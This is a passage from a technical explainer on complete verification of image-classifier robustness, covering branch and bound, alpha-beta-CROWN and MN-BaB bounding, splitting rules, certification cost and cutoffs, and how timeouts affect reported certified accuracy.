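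The two possible answers also differ in how easy they are to check. De Palma describes verification as NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed solution is quick to check. The solution here is a counterexample, which anyone can check with one pass through the network. A proof of robustness has no such shortcut in general, and checking it may mean going through the whole tree. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers of this annual competition for verifiers use the difference to settle disputes. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run the network on it. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

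Typical searches are far shorter than the worst case because most branches end early. When the verifier proves a case with j unstable neurons left, it can skip up to 2^j final cases. In the toy network, case 2 ended with h₂ still unstable. Splitting one neuron can also stabilize others. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers tighten the ranges of neurons after a split to slow the growth of the tree. If a neuron's new range no longer contains zero, the verifier doesn't need to split it.

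On the 49,402-ReLU network, the best splitting rule in the experiment by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues needed an average of 931 cases per image, excluding images that timed out. That is fewer than the 1,023 nodes in a full tree over nine unstable neurons.

### How α,β-CROWN bounds a case

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that combines branch and bound with an improved form of CROWN. The Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bound, and a network with a single ReLU is enough to show what each does. Let z = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 2, and let

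margin = 0.5 − z + 2·ReLU(z)

This equals 0.5 + |z|, so the true minimum is 0.5. Because the margin adds the ReLU, a lower bound on the margin needs a lower bound on the ReLU. CROWN uses a line through zero, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. (This α has nothing to do with the weight α in the MTL-IBP loss.) Substituting the line gives

margin ≥ 0.5 + (2α − 1)z

A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −1.5, while a slope of ½ cancels z and gives 0.5, which is exact. Xu and colleagues find good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the bound. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the verifier can stop after a few steps without risking a false proof.

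In a deeper network, adjusting the slopes also shrinks the triangles. Each neuron's triangle depends on the lower and upper limits of its input, and in later layers those limits are themselves computed from linear bounds, so adjusting the slopes in those bounds narrows the limits. Xu and colleagues found that this can produce tighter bounds than a linear-programming solver, which finds the best bound for fixed triangles but cannot shrink them.

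After a split, CROWN ignores the constraint that the split puts on z, and the multipliers β address this. Suppose the verifier splits the ReLU above. Where z ≤ 0, the margin is 0.5 − z, which is at least 0.5. But CROWN minimises this expression over the entire box, including points outside this case where z > 0, and gets −1.5 at z = 2. In the other case the margin is 0.5 + z, and CROWN gets −1.5 at z = −2. Both bounds are negative, and there is no neuron left to split.

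Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the condition that defines the case to the bound itself. For the case z ≤ 0, they add βz with β ≥ 0:

0.5 − z + βz

When z ≤ 0, βz is zero or negative, so the new expression is never larger than the margin, and its minimum over the whole box is a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 1, z cancels out and the bound is again 0.5. For the case z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz. Any allowed values of the slopes and multipliers keep the proof valid, and gradient ascent adjusts both together.

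The multipliers also expose cases that contain no input. Suppose one neuron has the input z and another has z − 1. The first cannot be inactive while the second is active, because z would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. If both conditions have the same multiplier β, the verifier adds

βz − β(z − 1) = β

to the bound. Raising β then raises the bound without limit, so it soon becomes positive and the verifier discards the case. CROWN without multipliers cannot detect such contradictions. Xu and colleagues therefore called a linear-programming solver for some cases, and Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is complete without one.

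Older branch-and-bound verifiers used linear programming for every case, which handles the split conditions correctly but is slow and hard to run on a GPU. β-CROWN consists mostly of matrix operations, which GPUs are built for. Each case needs the same operations with different numbers, so a GPU can process many cases at once. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues used β-CROWN bounds in the OVAL verifier. With two of their three splitting rules, they chose which neurons to split for 600 cases at a time, then bounded the resulting 1,200 cases together.

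Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems with a cutoff of one hour per problem. These are the results for 100 problems on the Base network. All three verifiers choose neurons using the BaBSR rule or a parallel version of it.

| Bounding method | Average time (s) | Average number of cases | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,367.78 | 1,021 | 36 |
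| CROWN with optimised slopes | 695.01 | 119,523 | 17 |
| β-CROWN | 226.06 | 509,609 | 6 |

β-CROWN went through about 2,250 cases per second, while linear programming took more than two seconds per case. Part of this difference comes from hardware, since the older results are from other publications. Still, the table shows why a large number of cases is not a sign of a poor verifier. β-CROWN examined the most cases and left the fewest problems undecided.

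α,β-CROWN won the VNN-COMP competition in 2021. It also came first in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. The current version adds further methods for tightening bounds and, on small networks, uses a mixed-integer solver. The competition covers many kinds of network and property, so first place does not guarantee that α,β-CROWN is the fastest choice for a particular CNN-7.

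### Bounding several neurons together

MN-BaB, the verifier used for the CTBENCH results, spends more time on each case so that it needs fewer cases. The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, which limits its precision however well the verifier chooses the slopes. In the two-neuron toy network, the triangles allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 3, although the sum never exceeds 2.

A constraint on both neurons together removes this error. The inputs to the two neurons are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Their sum is 2x₁ and their difference is 2x₂, so both the sum and the difference lie between −2 and 2. It follows that |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, and therefore

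h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2

With this constraint, the margin is at least 0.5 before any split, so the verifier needs to check one case instead of five. MN-BaB computes such constraints for groups of neurons and uses multipliers to add them to a CROWN-style bound, as β-CROWN does with the split conditions.

Ferrari and colleagues measured how this affects certified accuracy and average time on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. Both were trained adversarially, without a certified loss. ResNet6-B had stronger regularisation than ResNet6-A and lower standard accuracy (79% compared with 84%). The table gives the results for the first 100 test images at a radius of 1/255.

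| Verifier settings | ResNet6-A certified (%) | ResNet6-A time (s) | ResNet6-B certified (%) | ResNet6-B time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons, no splitting | 30 | 0.4 | 58 | 0.7 |
| Joint constraints, no splitting | 39 | 13.2 | 61 | 4.1 |
| Separate neurons, BaBSR splitting | 42 | 247.1 | 61 | 78.3 |
| Joint constraints, BaBSR splitting | 47 | 212.8 | 63 | 65.5 |
| Joint constraints, MN-BaB's own splitting rule | 55 | 170.7 | 67 | 37.8 |

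Without splitting, the joint constraints take 33 times as long on ResNet6-A. Once the verifier splits neurons, the constraints save time overall because they reduce the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000. MN-BaB's own splitting rule improves this further. It gives priority to neurons to which the joint constraints are most sensitive, and it divides the expected gain from each split by the computation it will need.

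The two networks differ as much as the methods do. With the best settings, verifying ResNet6-B takes less than a quarter of the time needed for ResNet6-A and leaves only 4 images undecided, compared with 20 for ResNet6-A. An attack puts the upper limit on certified accuracy at 71% for ResNet6-B and 75% for ResNet6-A. With only 100 images, differences of one or two points mean little, but the gap of 16 undecided images is far larger.

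Joint constraints help less on smaller or more heavily regularised networks. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, Ferrari and colleagues report certified accuracy of 46.1% for MN-BaB and 46.3% for β-CROWN. On a larger network, their best result is 51.5%, while Wang and colleagues report 51.6% for β-CROWN. If fast bounds are already fairly tight, checking many simple cases can work as well as checking a few that each take more computation.

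### Which neuron to split

At each step, a verifier may have hundreds of unstable neurons it could split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the scalability of verification as depending on this choice. Ideally, the verifier would try every possible split and keep the best, but that takes too long on all but the smallest networks, so verifiers estimate each split's benefit instead.

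De Palma, Bunel and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- SR, another name for BaBSR, estimates from a fast but loose linear bound how much each split would raise the lower bound.
- FSB uses the SR scores to make a shortlist, then computes bounds for the splits on it and picks the best one.
- UPB reuses numbers from the bound that the verifier has just computed, at the cost of one backward pass through the network.

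The UPB score for a neuron with input limits l and u is

score = weight of the triangle's upper side in the bound × (−l·u)/(u − l)

The second factor is the height of the upper side at zero, which is the largest gap between that side and the ReLU. In the toy network, both neurons have l = −2, u = 2 and a weight of 1, so both score 1. Splitting h₁ raised the bound by 1 in the inactive case, from −0.5 to 0.5, but did not raise it in the active case, so the score is only a rough estimate of the gain.

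The experiment used the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and two networks trained with IBP-R. The 2/255 network has 49,402 ReLUs, and the 8/255 network has 16,634. All three rules used the same bounding method and the same cutoff of 1,800 seconds. The average numbers of cases exclude images on which UPB or FSB timed out.

| Radius | Splitting rule | Average time (s) | Average number of cases | Timeouts (%) |
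|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | UPB | 113.42 | 931 | 5.70 |
| 2/255 | FSB | 127.65 | 1,244 | 6.22 |
| 2/255 | SR | 215.89 | 5,185 | 11.66 |
| 8/255 | UPB | 237.24 | 936 | 12.55 |
| 8/255 | FSB | 243.29 | 795 | 12.92 |
| 8/255 | SR | 303.76 | 6,745 | 15.13 |

The splitting rule affects how many images the verifier can decide before the cutoff. At 2/255, SR takes nearly twice as long as UPB and times out on 45 of the 386 images that the network classified correctly, compared with 22 for UPB. Changing only the splitting rule could therefore change certified accuracy on the 500 images by up to 4.6 points, with the same network and cutoff.

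The evidence for UPB over FSB is much weaker. UPB decided two more images at 2/255 and one more at 8/255, a difference that could easily change with another set of images. UPB's main advantage is that it needs less computation to choose a neuron. At 8/255, FSB needed fewer cases than UPB but took slightly longer because it spends more time on each choice. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues repeated the test on two networks trained with COLT, an older method that also combines attacks and bounds. SR was again much slower, and UPB reduced average time by less than 6% compared with FSB.

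Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with β-CROWN on the Base network. Replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average time from 226 to 118 seconds and the number of timeouts from six to three. A published certified accuracy therefore depends on both the verifier and its settings.

### Inputs that take a long time

The toy network also shows why some inputs take longer to verify. If we replace the constant 2.5 in the margin with c, the true minimum is c − 2 and the linear bound is c − 3. If c is above 3, the first bound proves the input robust. If c is below 2, evaluating the network where the bound is smallest gives a counterexample immediately. Only values between 2 and 3 require a split, because the input is robust but by less than the error of the bound.

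The effect of many unstable neurons is much stronger. Take ten copies of the toy network, each with its own two inputs, and subtract all twenty neurons from a single constant. Each pair of neurons contributes an error of 1, so the first linear bound is 10 below the true minimum. As in the five-node tree, removing the error of one pair takes three final cases. The number of final cases then depends on the true minimum margin:

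| True minimum margin | Pairs the verifier has to split | Final cases |
|---|---|---|
| above 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 3^5 = 243 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3^10 = 59,049 |

With a margin of 5.5, the verifier can leave the error of five pairs in place and still get a positive bound. With a margin of 0.5, one remaining error makes the bound negative, so the verifier has to split every pair in every part of the tree. Inputs with a small true margin and many unstable neurons are the slowest. An attack finds no counterexample because none exists, and the bounds stay negative until the search is deep in the tree. An input that is not robust can be just as slow if the attack misses its few counterexamples.

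Real searches show the same division between fast and slow inputs. On the Base network, β-CROWN with FSB decided more than 90% of the problems within 10 seconds, while three of the 100 reached the one-hour cutoff. Those three account for about 108 of the 118 seconds in the average, which is therefore far longer than a typical image takes. The other 97 averaged about 10.5 seconds.

Training can change both quantities. IBP-R runs its attacks over a larger box than the one to be verified (2.1 times the radius in the 2/255 experiment), which favours large margins. It also penalises the area of each neuron's triangle, −l·u/2, which favours neurons that are stable or have small errors. Mixed losses such as MTL-IBP encourage the same properties less directly. With a small weight on the IBP loss, a network can have enough unstable neurons that the first bound fails on many images, but few enough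 that branch and bound finishes on most of those images.

The remaining images are hard to settle by giving the verifier more time. In the example with ten pairs and a margin of 0.5, adding one more pair triples the number of final cases, so doubling the verifier's time would not be enough for it to finish.

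## Certifying a whole test set and what it costs

A published certified accuracy often covers 10,000 test images, and a few hundred of them can take longer to verify than all the others together. Researchers therefore settle as many images as possible with fast methods and run branch and bound only on those still undecided.

### The steps and their order

For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the unchanged image. If the label is wrong, drop the image, because it cannot count towards certified accuracy.
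2. Attack the image. If the attack finds a counterexample, the image is not robust and needs no further work.
3. Compute the IBP bounds on the margins. If they are all positive, count the image as certified.
4. Compute CROWN bounds with optimised slopes, and again count the image as certified if all of them are positive.
5. Run branch and bound until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or reaches the cutoff.

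Checking the label takes one pass through the network, and IBP takes about two. An attack with 50 steps and five restarts, the setting Müller and colleagues used to measure adversarial accuracy, takes 250 forward passes and 250 backward passes. Optimising the slopes repeats the CROWN computation many times, and branch and bound repeats that optimisation for every case.

An answer from any of the fast steps is final, so running them before branch and bound saves time without changing the result. The order of the attack and IBP hardly matters, since the attack can settle only non-robust images and IBP only robust ones. The attack can save the most time per image, because branch and bound may run until the cutoff on a non-robust image if the attack misses its counterexamples.

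Users don't have to build all of this themselves. α,β-CROWN and OVAL both run an attack, a fast bound and a tighter bound before they start splitting, according to *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025).

For their CTBENCH comparison, Mao and colleagues ran IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB on whatever was left, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. CROWN-IBP is here a way of verifying a network, although the training method of the same name uses the same bounds. It takes the ranges of the inner neurons from IBP and applies CROWN only to the final margins, which makes it faster and usually looser than CROWN with optimised slopes. Their percentages for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 translate into the following numbers of images, assuming that each verifier's figure includes the images that faster methods had already certified:

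| Outcome | IBP network | SABR network | MTL-IBP network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 3,251 | 2,214 | 2,118 |
| Counterexample found | 1,139 | 1,230 | 1,113 |
| Certified by IBP | 5,422 | 1,212 | 62 |
| Certified by CROWN-IBP | 35 | 3,267 | 2,269 |
| Certified by MN-BaB | 142 | 1,882 | 4,110 |
| Undecided | 11 | 195 | 328 |

The fast bounds and the attacks leave 153 images undecided for the IBP network and 4,438 for the MTL-IBP network, about 29 times as many. The numbers that reach MN-BaB are somewhat higher, because Mao and colleagues count the counterexamples MN-BaB finds together with those the attacks find.

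A good attack saves verification time. If nothing had found the 1,113 counterexamples for the MTL-IBP network and each of those images had run to the cutoff, verification would have taken another 309 hours. A tighter fast bound also saves time. On the MTL-IBP network of De Palma and colleagues, the better of CROWN and IBP left only 1,189 provable images for branch and bound, compared with 4,110 here. The two networks have different weights, so the bounds account for only part of that difference.

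Adding a second complete verifier at the end certifies very few additional images. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found only 15 images out of 10,000 that one certified and the other did not. Running both took much longer, so they used only MN-BaB for their main results.

### Four published protocols

Most of the figures for SABR and MTL-IBP come from evaluations that follow similar steps with different settings. The table lists the settings for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 in the original SABR and MTL-IBP papers, CTBENCH, and the 2026 study in which Kaulen and colleagues retuned the main methods.

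| Evaluation | Verifier | Cutoff per image | GPU | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR (2022) | MN-BaB | – | – | 10,000 |
| MTL-IBP (2023) | OVAL | up to 1,800 s | – | 10,000 |
| CTBENCH (2024) | MN-BaB | 1,000 s | Nvidia L4 at 2/255, RTX 2080 Ti at 8/255 | 10,000 |
| Retuned methods (2026) | α,β-CROWN | 1,000 s | Nvidia H100 | 10,000 |

A dash marks a setting to check in the original publication before repeating the evaluation.

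All the cutoffs are in seconds, so the amount of computation they allow depends on the hardware. An H100, a data-centre GPU, can bound far more cases in 1,000 seconds than an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card from 2018. Kaulen and colleagues also gave each run 14 processor cores and 220 GB of RAM. Repeating their protocol on a smaller machine is likely to produce more timeouts with the same weights.

### Adding up the bill

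The verifier's total running time is a sum over the images that reach it:

total time = Σ min(time the image needs, cutoff)

Each timeout adds the full cutoff to the total verification time. With a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, 1,433 timeouts (a count discussed in the next section) take 1,433,000 seconds, or about 398 hours on one machine, not including the time spent on images the verifier solved.

For each training method, Kaulen and colleagues report the average time per test image and the total time. Each total covers several networks, because the researchers verified a range of settings for each method. Dividing a method's total by 10,000 times its average gives the number of networks, which matches the number of configurations they list.

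| Dataset and radius | Training method | Average per image (s) | Total (h) | Networks | Hours per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 47.35 | 1,315 | 10 | 131 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 52.03 | 1,590 | 11 | 145 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 7.39 | 226 | 11 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 11.73 | 391 | 12 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 15.54 | 518 | 12 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 13.69 | 494 | 13 | 38 |
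| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.43 | 208 | 2 | 104 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 45.68 | 888 | 7 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 16.32 | 408 | 9 | 45 |

Certifying a single MTL-IBP network at 2/255 therefore takes about five and a half days on an H100, more than six times as long as certifying an IBP network. At 8/255 the times are similar, with IBP networks taking slightly longer on average. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the long certification times at 2/255 to the verifier gap, which is largest there.

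Each image can be verified independently, so splitting the work across several GPUs shortens the wait but leaves the total GPU hours unchanged. Verifying the ten MTL-IBP networks would take about two weeks on a machine with four H100s.

Verification can take much longer than training. In the CTBENCH comparison, the MTL-IBP network for 2/255 took 10 hours to train and 75 hours to certify on the same L4. The network for 8/255 took about 6 hours to train and 16 hours to certify on the 2080 Ti. The reported certification times for TinyImageNet are much shorter. The MTL-IBP network took 42 hours to train and 5,100 seconds (about 1.4 hours) to certify.

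The 85-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the cutoff. The network has 76 images with neither a proof nor a counterexample, and 76 full timeouts would take 21 hours. The time for the 2/255 network is also too short for 328 full timeouts, which would take 91 hours. Either some of the searches ended before the cutoff or several ran at once. So the search on an undecided image does not always run to the cutoff, and a time estimate based on the cutoff can be too high.

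### Choosing the cutoff

Kaulen and colleagues tested how much the long cutoff contributes. Reducing it from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 cut the total time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 to 208 hours and for SABR from 1,585 to 227 hours. (The 1,000-second totals differ by a few hours from those in the table above, which come from a different part of the same publication.) In the main text, they write that the shorter cutoff preserved the Pareto fronts, the sets of networks that no other network matches or beats on both standard and certified accuracy. In the appendix, they say more cautiously that 100 seconds are enough to recover most of the configurations on those fronts.

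Cutting the time limit to a tenth saves less compute than Kaulen and colleagues suggest. They describe a reduction of more than an order of magnitude, but compute falls by factors of 6.3 and 7.0 in the two examples. The reduction cannot exceed a factor of ten, because an image that runs for the full 1,000 seconds takes a tenth of that time under the shorter limit, while an image that finishes in 20 seconds takes just as long as before.

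The two totals also show that verification time is spread unevenly across the images. An image still running after 100 seconds can add at most 900 seconds to the difference between the totals. That difference is 1,104 hours for MTL-IBP, so at least 4,415 images across the ten networks, or about 440 per network, must run past 100 seconds. Each of these images also takes 100 seconds under the shorter cutoff, which limits their number to about 750 per network. Between 4% and 7.5% of the test images therefore account for at least 93% of the verification time.

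On TinyImageNet, producing nearly the same fronts required a cutoff of 250 seconds. This reduced the total time from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR.

A shorter cutoff can lower every certified accuracy on a Pareto front without changing which networks are on it. Kaulen and colleagues found that longer cutoffs shifted the fronts towards higher certified accuracy but usually changed them little otherwise. They recommend short cutoffs for finding good configurations and long ones for the final results in a publication. Someone choosing between ten networks can verify them all with a 100-second cutoff, then verify only the chosen one with a 1,000-second cutoff.

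This works less well for networks of different sizes. Kaulen and colleagues used 300 seconds when they compared CNN-7 with wider, narrower, deeper and shallower networks, and they warn that the shorter cutoff may favour the smaller ones. The verifier takes longer to bound each case on a large network, so it gets through fewer cases before the cutoff.

A single long run can give the scores at many shorter cutoffs if the time for each image is recorded. The score at 100 seconds, for example, counts only the proofs that finished by then. This assumes that the verifier searches the same way whatever the cutoff, which isn't always true. On two small fully connected networks, α,β-CROWN used a mixed-integer solver for the first 40% of its time limit, or 240 seconds with a cutoff of 600. Under the same rule, the solver would have only 40 seconds with a cutoff of 100, so the results could differ from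 those in the log.

### Stopping a search that will time out

A shorter cutoff stops every unfinished search at the same point, including those about to succeed. Kaulen and colleagues (2025) instead predict which searches will time out and stop only those.

Their method pauses the verifier every 10 seconds and collects numbers that describe the search. Some of these stay fixed for each image:

- the margin on the unchanged image and the smallest margin that the attack reached;
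- the bounds from the fast methods;
- the number of unstable neurons.

Others change as the search goes on:

- the number of cases so far, the number already bounded and the share already proved;
- the current lower bound for the whole box;
- the depth of the search tree;
- the number of batches that the GPU has completed and the time for the latest one.

At each checkpoint, a separate random forest, which combines the predictions of 200 decision trees, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the image will still be undecided at the cutoff. If the estimate exceeds a threshold θ, the method stops the search and records the image as undecided. A wrong prediction can therefore end the search before it finds a proof, but it cannot cause a non-robust image to be certified.

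The counts of cases and the current lower bound were the most useful numbers for α,β-CROWN. The fast bounds and the attack margin helped mainly at the early checkpoints. The number of unstable neurons contributed little, probably because the verifier never came close to exploring the full tree within the time limit.

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on eleven benchmarks with up to three verifiers and a 600-second cutoff. With θ = 0.99, it used 36% of the original running time on average. Among images still being verified after 10 seconds, it stopped work on 84% of those that would have timed out and 5% of those that the verifier would have solved.

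The two benchmarks closest to mixed losses use residual networks, a deeper design than CNN-7, trained with a combination of PGD and CROWN-IBP losses. Each has 500 images that neither an attack nor a fast bound could decide, at a radius of 1/255. These are the results with α,β-CROWN:

| Threshold θ | CIFAR-100 time (h) | CIFAR-100 solved | TinyImageNet time (h) | TinyImageNet solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
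| no early stopping | 24.73 | 361 | 14.63 | 421 |
| 0.99 | 4.91 | 360 | 4.54 | 421 |
| 0.9 | 2.07 | 356 | 2.14 | 418 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 343 | 1.43 | 404 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, setting θ = 0.99 cuts the time by 80%, with one fewer image solved. The saving is so large because most of the original time went to images that timed out. If each of the 139 unsolved images ran for 600 seconds, they took about 23 of the 24.73 hours, which leaves an average of 16 seconds for each solved image.

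Because the solutions were so fast, a shorter fixed cutoff would also have worked well. On CIFAR-100, a limit of roughly 90 seconds would have taken about as much time as θ = 0.99. The predictor's advantage over this simpler rule depends on how many of the 361 solutions took longer than 90 seconds. Given the average solution time, at most about 60 could have, and the number may have been far lower.

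Early stopping lost more solved images on some benchmarks. With α,β-CROWN on a small convolutional network for MNIST, it lost 10 of 979 solved images and cut running time by only 20%. The verifier had almost no timeouts on that network, so the forests had few examples to learn from.

The 64% saving also leaves out the time needed to produce the training data. Kaulen and colleagues first ran the verifier on every image until it finished or reached the cutoff, then replayed the recorded searches. They always trained the forests on four fifths of the images and tested them on the rest. In practice, the verifier has to run in full on the training images. If 1,000 of 10,000 images are enough for training and the other 9,000 take 36% of their usual time, the overall saving is 58%. If training needs four fifths of the images, the saving shrinks to 13%. Training each forest takes less than a quarter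 of a second.

The method would be most useful if forests trained on one network also worked on the next, for example when someone certifies ten similar MTL-IBP networks. The experiments do not test this, because each combination of benchmark and verifier had its own forests. They also do not include CNN-7 or MN-BaB.

### Settings that go wrong

The batch size, the number of cases that the GPU bounds at once, is the setting most likely to stop a run. In the 2026 study, Kaulen and colleagues used the largest batches that fitted on their hardware, which were 1,024 cases for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, 512 for a wider or deeper network and only 16 for TinyImageNet. A batch that is too large causes an out-of-memory error, which may appear only hours into a run, because a search fills the batch only once it has enough open cases, and easy images never get that far. If the evaluation script catches the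 error and moves on, the image is counted as undecided. An undecided image with a running time well below the cutoff in the log is a sign of this error.

A batch that is too small leaves the GPU partly idle, so the verifier bounds fewer cases per second and more images time out, all without raising an error. Running several searches on one GPU can have the same effect, because the time a search spends waiting for its turn counts toward the cutoff. Either problem shows up in the number of cases bounded per second.

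Errors in the radius are more dangerous because they can make the result look better. Many networks take normalised inputs: the code subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The radius has to be divided by the same number. If someone forgets this, the verifier proves robustness for a box with about a quarter of the intended radius, and certified accuracy comes out too high. It may exceed the adversarial accuracy at the correct radius, which is impossible in a correct evaluation.

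CNN-7 also contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using averages and variances. Research groups compute these statistics differently. For evaluation, De Palma and colleagues used statistics from both unchanged and perturbed images, while Mao and colleagues used statistics from the unchanged images of the whole training set. If the verifier loads the wrong statistics, its proofs apply to a different network. Comparing the standard accuracy in the verifier with that from the training code usually reveals the mismatch within minutes.

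Some verifiers cannot handle a given network. OVAL did not support the residual networks in the 2025 experiments, and Kaulen and colleagues left out MN-BaB because its public code was no longer maintained and had usable configurations for only a few benchmarks. These failures waste little time because they show up at the start. A poor configuration that still runs is harder to notice because its only symptom is more timeouts. In the 2026 study, Kaulen and colleagues kept the standard configuration of α,β-CROWN to avoid favouring any training method, although they note that careful tuning is crucial for strong results.

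The trial run on a few dozen undecided images can also catch most of these problems if it uses the full cutoff and records the result, running time and number of cases for each image.

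## How timeouts counted as failures change the score

A search that reaches the cutoff has found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the image. By convention, research on certified training counts these undecided images as not robust.

### Where the rule comes from and what it guarantees

The rule goes back at least to 2018, when Gowal and colleagues gave the mixed-integer solver Gurobi ten minutes for each test image. If time ran out, they ran it on a linear relaxation of the problem, which can prove robustness but not disprove it. If that failed too, they wrote, "we count the example as attackable". They pointed out that the verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) may therefore be too high.

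In their example, counting timeouts as failures could raise the verified error only slightly. On a small MNIST network trained with an older certified method, 3 of the 10,000 test images timed out at a radius of 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3. Even if the network was robust on all of these images, the verified error was too high by only 0.03, 0.18 and 0.58 percentage points.

The same reasoning works for any evaluation. Let N be the number of test images, V the number with a proof and U the number left undecided. Some unknown number R of the undecided images are in fact robust. Then

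certified accuracy = V/N  and  true robust accuracy = (V + R)/N

R is at least 0 and at most U, so

V/N ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ (V + U)/N

Certified accuracy is the lower end of this range, where R is assumed to be 0. The upper end counts every undecided image as robust. It is an adversarial accuracy because it includes every image on which neither the attack nor the verifier found an error.

The lower end is only as reliable as the verifier's proofs, and verifiers can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 3,164 solved problems for α,β-CROWN and one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers.

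### Six networks as ranges

The competition report also contains results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, where timeouts matter far more than they did in 2018. Three are standard CNN-7 networks, and three are wide versions with twice as many filters in the convolutional layers. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images per network with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

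| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts | Upper end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 658 (6.58%) | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 1,433 (14.33%) | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 134 (1.34%) | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 132 (1.32%) | 35.92 |
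| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 236 (2.36%) | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 401 (4.01%) | 32.36 |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 searches (4.99%) timed out. The upper ends assume that α,β-CROWN either proved or refuted robustness on every other image. If it crashed on some of them, those images are undecided too, and the upper ends should be higher.

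On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide network's. But the standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network's range contains the standard network's, so these results do not show which network is more robust.

If the same share p of the undecided images is robust for both networks, the wide network has 6,028 + 1,433p robust images and the standard network has 6,604 + 658p. The wide network is then ahead if p is above 576/775, or about 74%. Nobody knows p, and it may well differ between the two networks, but a value that high is quite possible, since neither an attack nor 1,000 seconds of search found an adversarial example for these images.

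At 8/255 the ranges are much narrower and overlap only between 35.49% and 35.92%. The standard network is ahead for every value of p. To overtake it, the wide network would have to be robust on at least 90 of its 132 undecided images, and the standard network on at most 42 of its 134. This is possible, but it would require two similar networks to differ greatly.

On TinyImageNet, the wide network has the higher certified accuracy despite more timeouts. It is ahead whenever p is the same for both networks, and its lead grows with p. The ranges overlap between 28.35% and 30.17%, so the order is likely but not proved.

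### Narrowing the range

A stronger attack can lower the upper end of a range. A longer cutoff can raise the lower end, and it can also lower the upper end because branch and bound sometimes finds a counterexample that the attack missed.

Plain PGD can miss many counterexamples. SoundnessBench, a set of 60 artificial problems in the 2026 competition, includes counterexamples that its designers made hard for attacks such as PGD to find. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches with PGD, found none of them. Vibecheck, which came second overall, found 39, and α,β-CROWN found 45. Adversarial accuracy measured with PGD alone could be far too high on a network with such counterexamples.

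The six MTL-IBP networks don't seem to be like that. On a competition benchmark of 60 images drawn from them, SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN. This suggests that a stronger attack would not lower the upper ends much and that many of the undecided images are robust. The evidence is weak, because α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 images undecided, and those may have counterexamples that are hard to find.

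The number of new results needed to settle a ranking helps show whether more computing time is worthwhile. At 8/255, the upper end of the wide network's range is only 43 images above the lower end of the standard network's, so 44 new proofs for the standard network or counterexamples for the wide one, in any combination, would prove that the standard network is more robust on this test set. On TinyImageNet, it would take 183 results of the opposite kind to prove that the wide network is ahead. At 2/255, it would take 858 results to prove that the standard network is ahead, or 1,235 to prove that the wide one is.

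Longer cutoffs bring diminishing returns because the search tree grows exponentially. In the earlier example with ten pairs of neurons, ten times as much computation would handle only about two more pairs.

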